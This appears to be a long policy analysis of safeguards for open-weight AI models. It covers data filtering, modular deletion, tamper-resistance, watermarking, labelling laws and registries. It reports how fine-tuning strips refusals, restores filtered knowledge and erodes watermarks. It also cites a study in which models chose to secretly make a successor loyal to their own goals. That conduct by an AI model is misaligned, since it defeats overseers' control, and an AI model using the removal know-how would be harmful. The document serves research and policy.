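A developer that plans to publish a model's weights has to deal with misuse before release. It can withhold a capability, so that someone who strips out the model's refusals still can't get the answer. Or it can include the capability, train the model not to use it for certain purposes, and try to make that training hard to undo. Withholding has worked better so far, though mostly in small models, and many norms don't correspond to a capability that a developer could withhold.

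### Keeping knowledge out of the training data

The most thorough public test of withholding is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), from the research group EleutherAI, AISI and the University of Oxford. The researchers trained several models from scratch, identical except that some were trained without certain biology texts. Each had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), which makes them small and weak by current standards. The study was motivated by concern about biological weapons, but the researchers tested the models on a fairly harmless stand-in, a public multiple-choice exam on related facts. They had to fix the exam first, because always picking the longest answer scored 46%.

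Their filter worked in two stages. A program searched every document for specialist terms taken from 24,453 biology papers. More than 90% of the documents contained fewer than two of those terms and went straight into the training data. A small classifier then selected which of the remaining documents to drop. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing power that training took. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every document the term search had flagged, about 8% of the pretraining documents, many of them harmless.

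The filtered models did no better than chance on a harder form of the exam, in which they couldn't compare the possible answers. They did about as well as the unfiltered model on general knowledge.

The researchers then attacked their own models by fine-tuning them on the kind of papers they had removed, for 10,000 steps (a step is one adjustment of the weights) and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models learned some of the biology but still scored noticeably below the unfiltered one. For comparison, they also attacked a model with circuit breaking, a defence that developers add after the main training to scramble the model's internal processing of a subject. That defence failed early, even when the new training text was non-biology text from Wikipedia.

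### What it costs to put the knowledge back

Ten thousand training steps cost little. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that someone with suitable data could reverse the safeguard for less than $100 of computing. That may be a little low, because the filtered models hadn't fully caught up when O'Brien and colleagues stopped training them, but even two or three times that amount would deter few people. In *Deep Ignorance*, EleutherAI's shorter account of their study, O'Brien and colleagues claim only that filtering makes a model resistant to such training, and do not expect it to withstand unlimited training on good data.

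O'Brien and colleagues put more hope in the scarcity of that data. They concede that anyone able to run 100 steps of fine-tuning can run thousands. But the exam and its accompanying papers cost over $200,000 to produce, and truly dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble. This argument is reasonable for a lone amateur but weaker for a state or a well-funded group. Scarcity would also have to stop everyone, because the first person to retrain the model can upload the result.

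Maiwald's team, which includes several AISI researchers, tested what happens when the attacker does have the data. They trained protein language models, which learn from protein sequences instead of text, and left out the viral proteins. This made the models worse at tasks involving viral proteins but left them about as good at other tasks. Fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored almost all of the lost performance. Fine-tuning larger models cost more, but the team estimated a cost of no more than about $80 for the largest, which had 3 billion parameters.

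Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested a stronger form of filtering, with medicine as another harmless stand-in. They hid individual words instead of dropping whole documents, because a model can learn a subject from stray passages in otherwise unrelated text. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as a model trained on unfiltered data with 1/7,000 of the computing power. When they dropped whole documents, the fraction was about 1/30. Both methods worked better on larger models.

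In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) went further than filtering. After every 50 steps of ordinary training, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting medical documents, the unwanted subject. They then measured how much fine-tuning on medical papers the model needed to predict such papers as well as a model trained on unfiltered data. A model with about 1 billion parameters needed 2.09 million tokens, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone.

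That is a twentyfold gain, but 2.09 million tokens is only about a hundredth of 1% of what the model had read in its original training. In the same test, word-by-word filtering of the kind that had produced the factor of 7,000 held out for just 0.23 million. A model can be very far behind and still catch up quickly once somebody gives it the right text. (The counts aren't comparable with the 300 million tokens in the biology study, which used larger models and an exam.)

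### When somebody supplies the answer

A model that lacks a fact can still use it if the fact is in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues tested models on 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models scored close to chance without the abstract and close to the unfiltered model with it. An agent that can search the web might find such passages itself. Circuit breaking prevented models from using the abstracts, but no defence held when the researchers also fine-tuned the model.

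How much this matters is unclear. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right paper could also read it without a model. A model that knows nothing about a subject may also be bad at searching for information about it. Human experts find answers in their own field more easily than novices do, and Casper and colleagues think the same could be true of language models, though they know of no direct test in large ones.

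OpenAI's experience with its open-weight model gpt-oss was less encouraging than the biology study. OpenAI had filtered the training data for hazardous biological knowledge and roughly halved several biology-related datasets. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability. OpenAI hadn't cut o4-mini's biology data in the same way. gpt-oss was about as good at biology as its general ability would predict, so the cut had apparently made little difference.

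Casper and colleagues count this as a case of ineffective filtering and suspect that the details of implementation matter. The amount of data removed seems important, because half of a large dataset can still teach a model the subject, whereas the *Deep Ignorance* filter was meant to remove the subject altogether. The OpenAI comparison also involved two separately developed models, so other differences between them could have hidden an effect. Outsiders can't settle the question because, as EleutherAI complains, developers who report filtering don't say how much they removed.

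### Modules that a developer can delete

Filtering produces one model, which lacks the filtered knowledge. A developer that also wants a version with that knowledge, say for vetted virology laboratories, has to pay for a second training run. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, July 2026) describes a cheaper method called gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), which the company AE Studio developed in collaboration with Anthropic.

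For each sensitive subject, such as virology, GRAM adds a small group of artificial neurons, called a module, to every layer of the model. When a training text is about virology, the model uses both its general weights and the virology module to predict it. The module always learns from the text, but the general weights learn from it only some of the time (half the time in one experiment), so most of what is specific to virology collects in the module. On ordinary text, the training software occasionally switches on a module at random, so that the general weights work equally well with or without it. After training, the developer can delete the virology module, which should remove most of the model's knowledge of virology.

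The researchers first tried this on children's stories, removing knowledge of a type of plot, such as an encounter with aliens. They then trained 800-million-parameter models on web text, code and scientific papers, with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Deleting a module removed knowledge of its subject about as well as filtering did. A single training run gave 16 possible versions of the model, because each of the four modules could be kept or deleted.

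Finally, the researchers tested models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. GRAM's results were close to those of filtering at every size. After the module was removed, larger models fell further behind ordinary ones on virology than smaller models did. In a blog post about the work, Roland and colleagues caution that this is a relative measure, and that in absolute terms larger models are still better at the removed subjects.

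GRAM clearly outperformed filtering when the labels were incomplete, as they would be in practice. With labels on only half of the training data, a filter lets the unlabelled virology through and the whole model learns from it. In GRAM, much of the unlabelled virology still ended up in the virology module. After deletion, the GRAM model was about as good at the removed subjects as an ordinary model 60% of the way through its training, compared with 85% for filtering. It therefore kept substantial ability in those subjects, though some of this probably reflects plain English and general science, which nobody was trying to remove.

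The tampering tests were mild. The researchers retrained the models on about half a million tokens from each removed subject, about 600 times less than in the biology study. GRAM resisted this retraining about as well as filtering did, but Roland and colleagues expect that an attacker with much more data or computing power would recover at least part of the knowledge. They also don't know what happens to the separation when a developer trains the raw model into an assistant. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any production model and isn't sure it ever will, according to its summary, *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*.

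If GRAM worked at full scale, a developer could keep the complete model on its own servers for vetted customers and publish a copy without the sensitive modules. Roland and colleagues suggest such releases as a possible use. The developer would then choose between open and closed for each subject instead of for the whole model.

### Training a model to resist retraining

Tamper-resistant training is meant to make refusals last in a model that already has the capability. The developer may, for example, simulate an attacker's fine-tuning during training and adjust the weights until the attack stops working. Researchers test the result by fine-tuning the model on harmful examples and measuring how soon it complies. They should also check that the model can still do ordinary tasks afterward, because one that complies but produces nonsense is of little use to an attacker.

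The inventors of these methods often report that the methods withstand thousands of steps or more. Casper and colleagues find that when other researchers attack them, the best withstand only several hundred, and the more durable ones tend to damage the model's knowledge and fluency. Part of the difference arises because a defence that stops an attack can fail when the attacker changes a setting, and inventors may test only a few of the settings that a real attacker could try.

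*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) provides a common test for comparing claims that a model resists tampering. The study applied nine kinds of tampering to 21 open-weight models, five of which had published defences, and tried 40 settings for each pairing of model and attack. For every model, at least one attack made it highly compliant with harmful requests while reducing its score on a general test by no more than a tenth.

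The likely reason is that these methods, like ordinary refusal training, leave the capability in place. Rathi and Radford argue that a capability is extremely hard to remove once a model has learned it. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that there may be a fundamental limit to what later training can achieve, and they suggest using such methods during the original training instead, which is roughly what Glarou and Jaggi later did.

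### Testing for the worst case

A developer that can't prevent tampering can at least test before release what a tamperer could gain. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in 2025, Wallace and colleagues simulated an attacker with technical expertise, good training software and millions of dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They trained the model not to refuse requests, then made it as capable as they could in biology and hacking.

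Overall, the altered gpt-oss did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High", the level at which it considers a model to significantly increase existing risks of severe harm. Compared with the open-weight models already available, the altered model was at most slightly better in biology and did not advance the frontier much. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

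The comparison was stricter than necessary in one respect, because the rival open-weight models hadn't had the same extra training and so looked weaker than they would be in an attacker's hands. But it was also lenient, because if each new model can be slightly more dangerous than those already published, many small increases can add up to a large one. OpenAI could also test only with 2025 methods, whereas attackers will be able to use later ones on the same weights.

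Still, Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported a test of this kind before release. Such a test gives the developer some idea of what will happen when people remove the model's norms, though it doesn't make any norm harder to remove.

### Locking the weights to approved hardware

Another approach is to publish the weights in a form that only certain machines can use. In *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware*, Clifford, Saravanan and colleagues (2024) scrambled a model's weights with a key derived from the chip meant to run it. The key might come from the number of clock cycles the chip takes to do a sum, or from tiny rounding errors in its arithmetic. An approved chip reproduces the key and unscrambles the weights as it runs the model. On other chips the weights are useless, although a weaker type of lock only makes the model run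 slowly or make more mistakes.

Clifford and colleagues state that none of their locks provides security on its own. The locks are meant to keep a stolen model from running on other hardware, not to stop someone who has the approved hardware. In a public release, any customer could have that hardware, and a single customer who extracted the unlocked weights could publish them.

If a hardware lock did hold, it could, unlike filtering, protect any norm, including a duty to disclose, because users could not get at the weights to retrain them. But users would lose much of what they wanted from an open-weight model. They could not adapt it or move it to cheaper machines, and whoever approved the hardware would decide who could run it. Casper and colleagues don't regard such releases as open-weight in the traditional sense, since users can't run the full model independently. They expect hardware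 locks to be useful in niche applications at best, perhaps as a stage before full release.

### Norms that are not about knowledge

Filtering suits a norm such as "give no help with dangerous virology" because virology consists of particular facts, which a model learns from a fairly small share of its training documents. A tendency doesn't come from a few documents in the same way. O'Brien and colleagues examined models that another team had trained on data with toxic and harmful text filtered out, and found that they did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered models. They speculate that a model needs no precise knowledge to be abusive or to go along with a harmful request. This would explain the difference Casper and colleagues report between filtering out whole sciences and filtering out simpler propensities.

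Duties to disclose, to register and to obey the law depend on a model's dispositions, so filtering helps enforce them no more than it would have helped keep the imaginary chatbot Anna honest. An agent that buys concert tickets uses the same skills whether or not its owner has registered it, so a developer can't remove its ability to buy tickets unregistered without removing its ability to buy them at all. Obeying the law may even require more knowledge of crime, since a model has to recognise a fraud to refuse to take part in it.

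Hacking is a capability that is hard to withhold, because attackers and defenders look for the same flaws. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering training data can make a model less useful to attackers without also making it less useful to defenders. A developer that wants to publish a good programming model will probably have to leave most of this knowledge in and rely on the model to refuse harmful requests.

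Developers may be able to instil dispositions more deeply than they usually do. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) added synthetic documents about well-behaved AI systems to the original training data of a 6.9-billion-parameter model, about 1% of the total. In scenarios with two options, one of them misaligned (such as secretly making a successor loyal to the model's own goals), the model chose the misaligned option 9% of the time, compared with 45% for a model trained without the extra documents. After both models received the same instruction and safety training, and were prompted to behave well, the rates were 9% and 34%.

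This is a promising way to improve the behaviour of models that nobody tampers with. But ordinary safety training isn't meant to remove good behaviour, so surviving it is little evidence that the behaviour would survive an owner who wants Anna to lie. Tice and colleagues also gave one model extra documents about badly behaved AI. After ordinary safety training, that model chose the misaligned option less often than a model given no extra documents, although other ways of adding such material had a more lasting effect. If routine training can reverse a bad disposition, someone with the weights can presumably reverse a good one, and there is little reason yet to think this would be much harder than removing a refusal.

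## Do watermarks and labelling duties work for open models?

Marking AI output is the clearest case of lawmakers requiring a norm to be built into the system. The European Union, California and China all now require companies to mark what their systems produce so that software can recognise it later. The results on filtering and refusals concern knowledge and dispositions, and a mark is neither, so they don't settle whether a mark can last in a model that anyone can download. If separate software adds the mark, the user can turn it off. Marks trained into the weights last longer, but further training still wears them away.

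### Three kinds of mark

The simplest mark is metadata, a label attached to a file that can name the AI system and give the time. The developer can sign the label with a secret key so that anyone can check whether somebody has altered it. The best-known standard for such labels comes from an industry group, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative* points out that C2PA itself says people can remove the metadata. A signature can't reveal that someone has removed it.

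Someone who runs their own copy of a model can leave the label off. Signing is also difficult on a private computer, because a secret key included in the download would let anyone sign whatever they like, but without it the local copy can't sign in the developer's name. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a voluntary guide to the EU's marking rules, requires companies to keep their signing keys secret except where this is impossible, as it can be on a user's own machine.

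A watermark is part of the content, such as a faint pattern spread across a picture's pixels, so it can survive a change of file format that discards the metadata. When Stability AI released the image model Stable Diffusion in August 2022, the published code ran each finished picture through a watermarking library. Users could delete the line that called the library, and developers of other programs that ran the model could leave it out. The model's weights did not contain the watermark, so removing it took no training and did not otherwise affect the pictures.

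A developer can also train the watermark into the weights by fine-tuning the model until its ordinary output carries the watermark, whichever program runs it. The user then has to change the weights or rework the output to remove it.

### Detecting a watermark in text

One common method of watermarking text splits the vocabulary into two equal halves, green and red, before each new word is chosen. The software uses a secret key and the previous word to make the split, then makes the green words slightly more likely. The halves change at every word, so a reader is unlikely to notice. A detector with the key can recreate the halves and count the green words without the model.

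In a 200-word text, a writer who doesn't know the lists will pick a green word about half the time, so the expected count is 100, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 7.1. A count of 140 is 5.7 standard deviations above that, and a count at least that high would occur by chance in fewer than one in 100 million unmarked texts. If somebody paraphrases the text and the count falls to 120, the chance rises to about one in 350. That is still suspicious in a single essay, but a website that used 120 as its threshold would wrongly flag nearly 3,000 of every million human texts.

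Watermarks are harder to detect in short texts. If 14 words out of 20 are green, the share is the same as in the first case, but chance alone would produce such a result about 6% of the time. The European Commission's code exempts very short text for this sort of reason, although it calls for a watermark in free-form text of more than 200 tokens. The imaginary chatbot Anna mostly sends short messages, so even if her model were watermarked, no single reply would be enough to identify her as a chatbot, though a detector could combine a week of replies.

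### How long a mark in the weights lasts

A developer can put a detectable pattern into open weights by training the model to imitate watermarked text, or by more direct methods.

*Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (2025) drew on earlier research and popular models on Hugging Face to identify four common changes that a watermark should withstand: compressing the weights (quantization), removing some of them (pruning), combining the weights of several related models (merging), and training the model further (fine-tuning). Most people who make these changes want a smaller or more useful model and have no interest in the watermark, so a watermark that can't withstand them will often disappear by accident.

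Merging now looks like a manageable problem for watermarks. *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (2026) presents a watermark that survived every merging method tested, unlike earlier watermarks. Merging also partly reversed the damage from fine-tuning, making the watermark easier to detect than in the fine-tuned model alone. Before merging, the watermark reduced text quality about as much as an established one of similar strength. The merged models still combined the skills of their source models.

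Fine-tuning is harder to withstand. *OpenStamp* (2026) compared four watermarks in the weights of Llama-2-7B, an older Meta model. To imitate an attacker, the researchers fine-tuned the model for 2,500 steps on about 60 million tokens of web text. Every 500 steps, they set each detector to wrongly flag 1% of unmarked texts and measured how many marked ones it caught. In the example above, that setting would mean flagging any text with 117 or more green words. All four watermarks weakened, but the paper's new watermark, also called OpenStamp, remained the easiest to detect.

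The attack used sixty million tokens, far more than the 100 or so examples that can undo a model's refusals, so a watermark in the weights may be harder to remove than refusals are. But the attacker needed only ordinary web text, which is free, whereas restoring filtered biology knowledge requires finding specialised papers. Training that isn't meant as an attack can also weaken a watermark. *OpenStamp* notes that after a model has been fine-tuned to follow instructions, its watermark can remain strong in general text but weaken in its answers to instructions, which are most of what people want from it.

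A watermark is of little use to the public without a detector, but people who want to remove the mark can use the same detector to check their progress. They can retrain the model or paraphrase its output until the detector no longer finds the mark. The European Commission's code lets companies restrict detectors for free-form text to verified experts, such as journalists and researchers, on the grounds that the results may mislead other people. This would slow attackers down, but it would also prevent most readers from checking a text themselves.

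### Europe puts the duty on systems

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to add machine-readable marks to the output and make it detectable, as far as technically feasible. New systems have had to comply since 2 August 2026. Those already on the market had until 2 December, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The amending law that granted this extension took effect six days before the August date, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026).

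The Act exempts many open-source systems from its other duties but not from this one. Developers who publish only a model's weights are not covered, however, because Article 50 applies to systems and a model alone is not a system. The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) confirm this and only encourage such developers to build in marks. A model becomes a system when somebody adds components such as a user interface. Whoever does so and offers the system under their own name is the provider and must mark its output. They may rely on a watermark that the model's developer built in, but they remain responsible if it doesn't meet the standard.

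A company that builds a European writing app on DeepSeek's weights would therefore have to mark the app's text, while DeepSeek would have the duty only for its own service. This division seems sensible because the app company controls the software that runs the model and regulators can usually find it. People who use AI for purely personal purposes have no duty to label deepfakes. In one of the European Commission's examples, this holds even when they post them on social media. The supplier of their software must still mark these deepfakes, but a hobbyist who assembles the software around downloaded weights may have no supplier to hold responsible.

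The code of practice gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply. For most pictures, video and audio, it requires both signed metadata and an invisible watermark, because no single technique is good enough yet. Plain text can't carry metadata, so the code accepts a watermark alone.

The first draft suggested that open models carry marks encoded in their weights during training, according to JD Supra's *EU AI Act*. In the final version, developers are only "encouraged" to watermark at the model level. Companies must also forbid their customers to strip metadata, but for an open-source release a note in the documentation is enough. The drafters acknowledge that "downstream compliance and enforcement cannot be guaranteed".

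Because fine-tuning can remove watermarks, the drafters were probably right not to require durable marks in weights. But this leaves developers to add such marks voluntarily. The European Commission (2026) lists 95 signatories to the code's section on marking, including Meta, Mistral and the image company Black Forest Labs, all of which have published weights. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba are not on the list.

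### California reaches licensees and download sites

California's SB 942 (2024) covers pictures, video and audio but does not require text to be marked. AB 853, a 2025 amendment, postponed the law's start to 2 August 2026 and added duties for websites and camera makers. SB 1000 then rewrote much of the law, effective 30 September 2026, according to National Law Review's *California Enacts AI Spokespeople, Chatbots and Content Disclosures Laws* (2026).

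The new text of California's law (CalMatters, 2026) requires anyone who produces a generative system that the public can use in the state to add a hidden disclosure to its output, giving the provider, the system and the time. The law previously covered only systems with more than a million monthly users. The new text defines a system as an AI that can generate synthetic content, which probably includes a bare image model. A developer who publishes weights may therefore have a duty in California that it doesn't have in Europe.

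The disclosure must be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", but only where that is technically feasible. This condition may exempt open-weight models from almost all of the requirement, since a user with the weights can easily avoid most marks.

California has also softened its rules for licensees. According to Orrick's *California AI Transparency Act and Amendment*, a developer originally had to require licensees by contract to keep the marking function, and had to revoke a licence within 96 hours of learning that the licensee had disabled it. Now the developer must tell licensees what the law requires of them. If it learns that an identifiable licensee has disabled the marking function, it has 72 hours to end the licence or send a notice. A notified licensee has 96 hours to repair the system or stop using it, and to report back. If the licensee does neither, the developer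 must inform the state's Attorney General.

The developer doesn't have to look for violations and seldom knows who has downloaded a model from a public site, so the procedure will matter mostly for licensees who signed a contract. TechNet, an industry group, nevertheless complained that an earlier version of SB 1000 made developers police other companies, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California AI Transparency Act* (2026).

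Under *AB 853* (CalMatters, 2025), from 1 January 2027, a site that offers weights or source code for download, such as Hugging Face, may not knowingly make available a generative system that doesn't place the required disclosures.

The rule's effect depends on how courts read it. Stable Diffusion's weights placed no mark by themselves, but the code published with them did. If publishing marking code with the weights is enough, the rule will do little to stop users from removing the mark by deleting a line of code. If the weights have to produce the mark unaided, sites might have to remove a large share of open image models. The word "knowingly" limits the rule on either reading, because a site can't test everything that people upload. The penalty is $5,000 per violation. Each day counts as a new violation for developers and large platforms, but not for download sites.

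From 1 January, platforms with more than 2 million monthly users must also check what people post for provenance data and show that data to viewers, and they must not knowingly remove it. A further amendment, AB 2713, clarifies that they can ignore data that doesn't fit a widely adopted standard (text published by CalMatters, 2026). An experimental watermark that only its inventors can read would therefore have no effect on these platforms, however durable it was.

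### China relies more on platforms

China's Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content took effect on 1 September 2025. Companies that offer generative services to the public must put a hidden label in each file's metadata, with the provider's name or code and a reference number for the content. In many cases they must add a visible label too. If a user asks for a copy without the visible label, the company can supply one if it explains the user's own duties and keeps a record for at least six months.

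These duties apply to services. DeepSeek has to label what its Chinese app produces, but the Measures don't require it to build a mark into the weights it publishes.

Platforms have to check uploaded files for hidden labels and tell viewers when they find one. If a file has no hidden label but the uploader declares that AI made it, the platform must describe it as possibly AI-generated. If there is neither a label nor a declaration but the platform detects other traces of AI, it must describe the file as suspected AI-generated content.

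Forensic detection, which looks for signs of AI in the content itself, is the most relevant of these categories to open models because it can catch content that nobody marked. It is also the least reliable, and the European code's drafters considered it too immature to meet the AI Act's standards.

The Chinese rules also forbid anyone to remove or forge labels maliciously, or to provide tools for doing so. California's legislators considered a ban on removal tools in 2025 and dropped it before AB 853 passed.

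The three laws divide the work as follows.

| | EU, Article 50(2) | California, as amended | China's Measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer that only publishes weights | No duty to mark | Probably must mark, where feasible | No duty to mark |
| Company that builds on the weights | Must mark if it offers a system under its own name | Must mark if it produces a public system; as a licensee, must repair or stop after a notice | Must label if it offers a public service |
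| Site that hosts the weights | No duty | May not knowingly offer systems that don't mark (from 2027) | No duty to check models |
| Platform that shows the output | No duty, but encouraged to keep marks | Must detect, show and keep standard marks, if large (from 2027) | Must check for labels and warn viewers |

### Is it enough to mark most content?

None of these laws will stop a determined deceiver with an open-weight model, but their supporters can reply that this was never the aim. Most people who make pictures with AI aren't trying to fool anyone and won't bother to switch a mark off. If platforms recognise those pictures automatically, viewers will at least know where much of what they see comes from.

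That benefit is real, but it has little to do with the worst cases. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes a fraud in Hong Kong in which a company lost $25.6 million after an employee joined a video call where the chief financial officer and all the other colleagues were fake. Criminals who go to such trouble will not leave a watermark switched on. The committee also describes apps, some of them built on open-source models, that schoolboys have used to make nude pictures of their classmates. A mark might help a girl prove the picture is fake, but it wouldn't undo the humiliation.

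Partial marking could make deception easier. Senator Becker, who wrote SB 1000, warned that visible labels suggest that unlabelled content is authentic, whether or not it is.

An example with invented numbers shows why this worry is reasonable. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 pictures come from cameras and 400 from AI, and that 20 of the AI pictures are meant to deceive. If 360 of the 380 honest AI pictures are marked and none of the deceptive ones are, 640 pictures remain unmarked. Only 40 of these, or 6%, come from AI, compared with 40% of all the pictures, so a viewer who assumes that an unmarked picture is probably a photograph will usually be right. But deceptive pictures make up 3% of the unmarked pictures, compared with 2% of the whole collection, so viewers who become less careful with unmarked pictures do so where deception is more common.

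How serious this problem is depends on how people react, which the numbers don't measure. The SB 1000 rewrite dropped the duty to offer users a visible label but kept the duty to embed a hidden one, which may reduce the problem a little. But platforms must still tell viewers when they find a hidden mark, so viewers can draw the same mistaken conclusion when they see no such notice.

False watermarks are also a danger. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explains that someone can feed a genuine photograph into an AI system and get it back unchanged except for a watermark. A politician caught on camera could do this to make real evidence look AI-generated.

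Marking authentic content too may be a better answer to both problems. California's AB 853 requires makers of cameras and phones first produced for sale in the state from 2028 to offer a hidden disclosure naming the device and the time, and to switch it on by default where feasible. A missing mark would then mean only that the origin is unknown. Public weights don't weaken this approach, because a person who downloads an image model doesn't get a camera maker's signing key. But they can display a fake on a good screen and photograph it with a camera that signs its pictures.

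## Can a duty to register reach models and agents built on open weights?

A duty to register can reach open-weight models, but mainly through the people who deal with them. If a company must check for registration before it buys a model's services or signs a contract with an agent, it can refuse unregistered ones even if someone has modified the weights. If nobody checks, only those who choose to comply with the duty will register.

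A law could require developers to register their models, operators to register individual agents, or companies that provide agents to register themselves. Registering models mostly informs the government about what developers have built. Registering agents lets the people who deal with them find out whom to hold responsible. Registering companies gives a regulator somebody to discipline, and a company's entry need not mention any model.

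### Registering a model

*It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023) proposed requiring developers of the largest models to describe each model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities to the government in confidence. Developers would not have to hand over the weights or the data themselves. The threshold would be slightly above GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model. Models would not have to pass any test. The aim was to let officials see who was building which models, which they then knew only from what companies chose to publish.

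The proposal would also have made it illegal to use an unregistered model above the threshold. In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Hadfield (2026) explains that commercial buyers would face penalties if they failed to check a model's registration, much as employers do if they fail to check that a new worker may legally work in the country. Developers would then have a commercial reason to register, and the state would need fewer inspectors. The government could also suspend registrations, for example if one developer reported a dangerous ability that others had not yet tested for, and buyers would then have to stop using the models. Hadfield suggests that a buyer's software might check the registration every time it calls a model.

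*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024), which Hadfield co-wrote, develops the proposal in more detail. The public could look up whether a model was registered but could not see the rest of its entry. Developers would receive digital certificates to show their customers, and businesses that used unregistered models would pay fines. According to the report, checking registration would probably work best between businesses, because prosecuting every member of the public who uses a chatbot would waste public money.

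McKernon and colleagues also point out that an open-weight model has no single point of access to shut off, but a check by buyers can work without one. If the government suspended Kimi K3, business customers would have to stop buying it from all seven companies that offered it on its first day. The government could close much of the commercial market for an open-weight model this way without finding or deleting any copies.

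Developers of open models have less incentive to register. Hadfield argues that foreign developers will register to get access to the market, but a developer that gives its weights away may not be selling anything there. If Moonshot refused to register, American companies would lose the right to use Kimi K3, while Moonshot might lose only some income. A registry could let a hosting company register the model instead, as European law makes importers register chemicals. But the host often couldn't fill in the form because, as Hadfield notes, many developers of open models keep their methods and data secret.

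### Downloaded and altered copies

Hadfield leaves open whether a business should have to check registration when it downloads an open-weight model and uses it only for its own internal work. She says the answer depends on the risks such models pose. Her 2023 proposal seems stricter, since it would have covered anyone who used an unregistered model above the threshold.

A check on internal use would be hard to enforce because the business would be checking itself. No supplier sees the model running, and the model does not rely on an outside service that would refuse its calls once the government suspended the registration. A bank with auditors would probably comply anyway, but a small firm could keep using a suspended model it found useful, and an inspector would have to examine its computers to find out. Exempting internal use seems worse, though, because the off-switch would then not apply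 even to companies willing to obey it.

Hadfield's reason for not settling the matter is out of date. She writes that open-weight models fall below the proposed threshold because they are "considerably smaller than GPT4". OpenAI has never published GPT-4's size, but the largest model McKernon and colleagues found listed in 2024 had 1.6 trillion parameters, and Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion. Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public closed models in December 2026, so it is far more capable than anything available in 2023.

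Whether a registry would cover these models depends on how its threshold changes. A threshold fixed near GPT-4's level would easily cover them. But Hadfield expected the threshold to rise with the frontier, and one that always sat just above the best existing models would miss open-weight models for as long as they trailed closed ones. Developers could then release open-weight models, unregistered, with abilities that closed developers had to report a few months earlier. McKernon and colleagues suggest requiring registration for models that meet any one of several thresholds, including 10^26 operations of training computation and a trillion parameters in use at once. Because some models use only a fraction of their parameters at a time, even Kimi K3 might not meet the parameter threshold.

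Altered copies are harder for a registry to cover. McKernon and colleagues would let a developer register related versions as a family. A new version would need a full entry only if it exceeded the best earlier ones by some margin, such as 20%, in size, training computation, data or a dangerous ability, or if enough time had passed. Otherwise the developer would only report its name. A copy trained not to refuse is the same size as the original and has had almost the same training. It might score higher on a test of dangerous abilities, but the person who altered it has little reason to run one. McKernon and colleagues also want every registrant to be a legal entity with an address, a requirement that an anonymous Hugging Face account doesn't meet.

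A registry could store a digital fingerprint of each weights file, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single weight. A company could then confirm that its download was the registered version. But a customer who uses the model over the internet cannot make this check, because they never see the file. The fingerprint also changes when someone compresses the model or fine-tunes it for a harmless purpose. A government can therefore learn a good deal from registration about the models developers release, but much less about the copies people run.

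### Registering an agent

Hadfield's case for registering agents is about accountability. If an agent breaks a contract, the injured party has to know whom to sue and where to deliver the papers. Corporations already solve this problem by registering a name and an address for legal documents, so nobody has to track down the shareholders.

The agents of mid-2025 hardly needed this, because users had to enter their own names and card details for every purchase. But developers want agents to work for days without that help. Hadfield cites a test proposed by Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, in which an agent must turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website. Such an agent might commission market research, hire people and sign contracts with suppliers who have never heard of its owner.

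Hadfield sees two ways the law could assign liability for what an agent does. It could hold the user, or the developer serving the underlying model, liable, in which case the registry must link each agent to a responsible person or company. Or it could let agents own property and be sued in their own names, in which case they would also need assets or insurance to pay claims. Under the first option, liability for an agent built on a downloaded model would more likely fall on the user, because the developer isn't serving the model and may not know the agent exists. Under either option, Hadfield would have people check that an agent is registered before dealing with it, so that a misbehaving agent would lose most of its commercial value if its registration were revoked.

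In *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026) also want agents to identify themselves and the people they act for. They think developers could build the identifiers from existing standards such as OAuth 2.0, which lets people give one app limited access to an account on another. On sites that people can use anonymously, an agent would prove that somebody had authorised it without revealing who. The software around the model can hold this credential, so it works equally well with open and closed weights.

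### Senator Warner's bill

In June 2026 US Senator Mark Warner published a draft of the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which would require companies that provide agents to register. Its main purpose is to stop large platforms from shutting out agents that compete with their own. Users of any platform with more than 50 million American customers could appoint an agent to shop, post or manage their accounts, and the platform would have to provide an interface for it. The agent's provider would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, before the agent used that interface.

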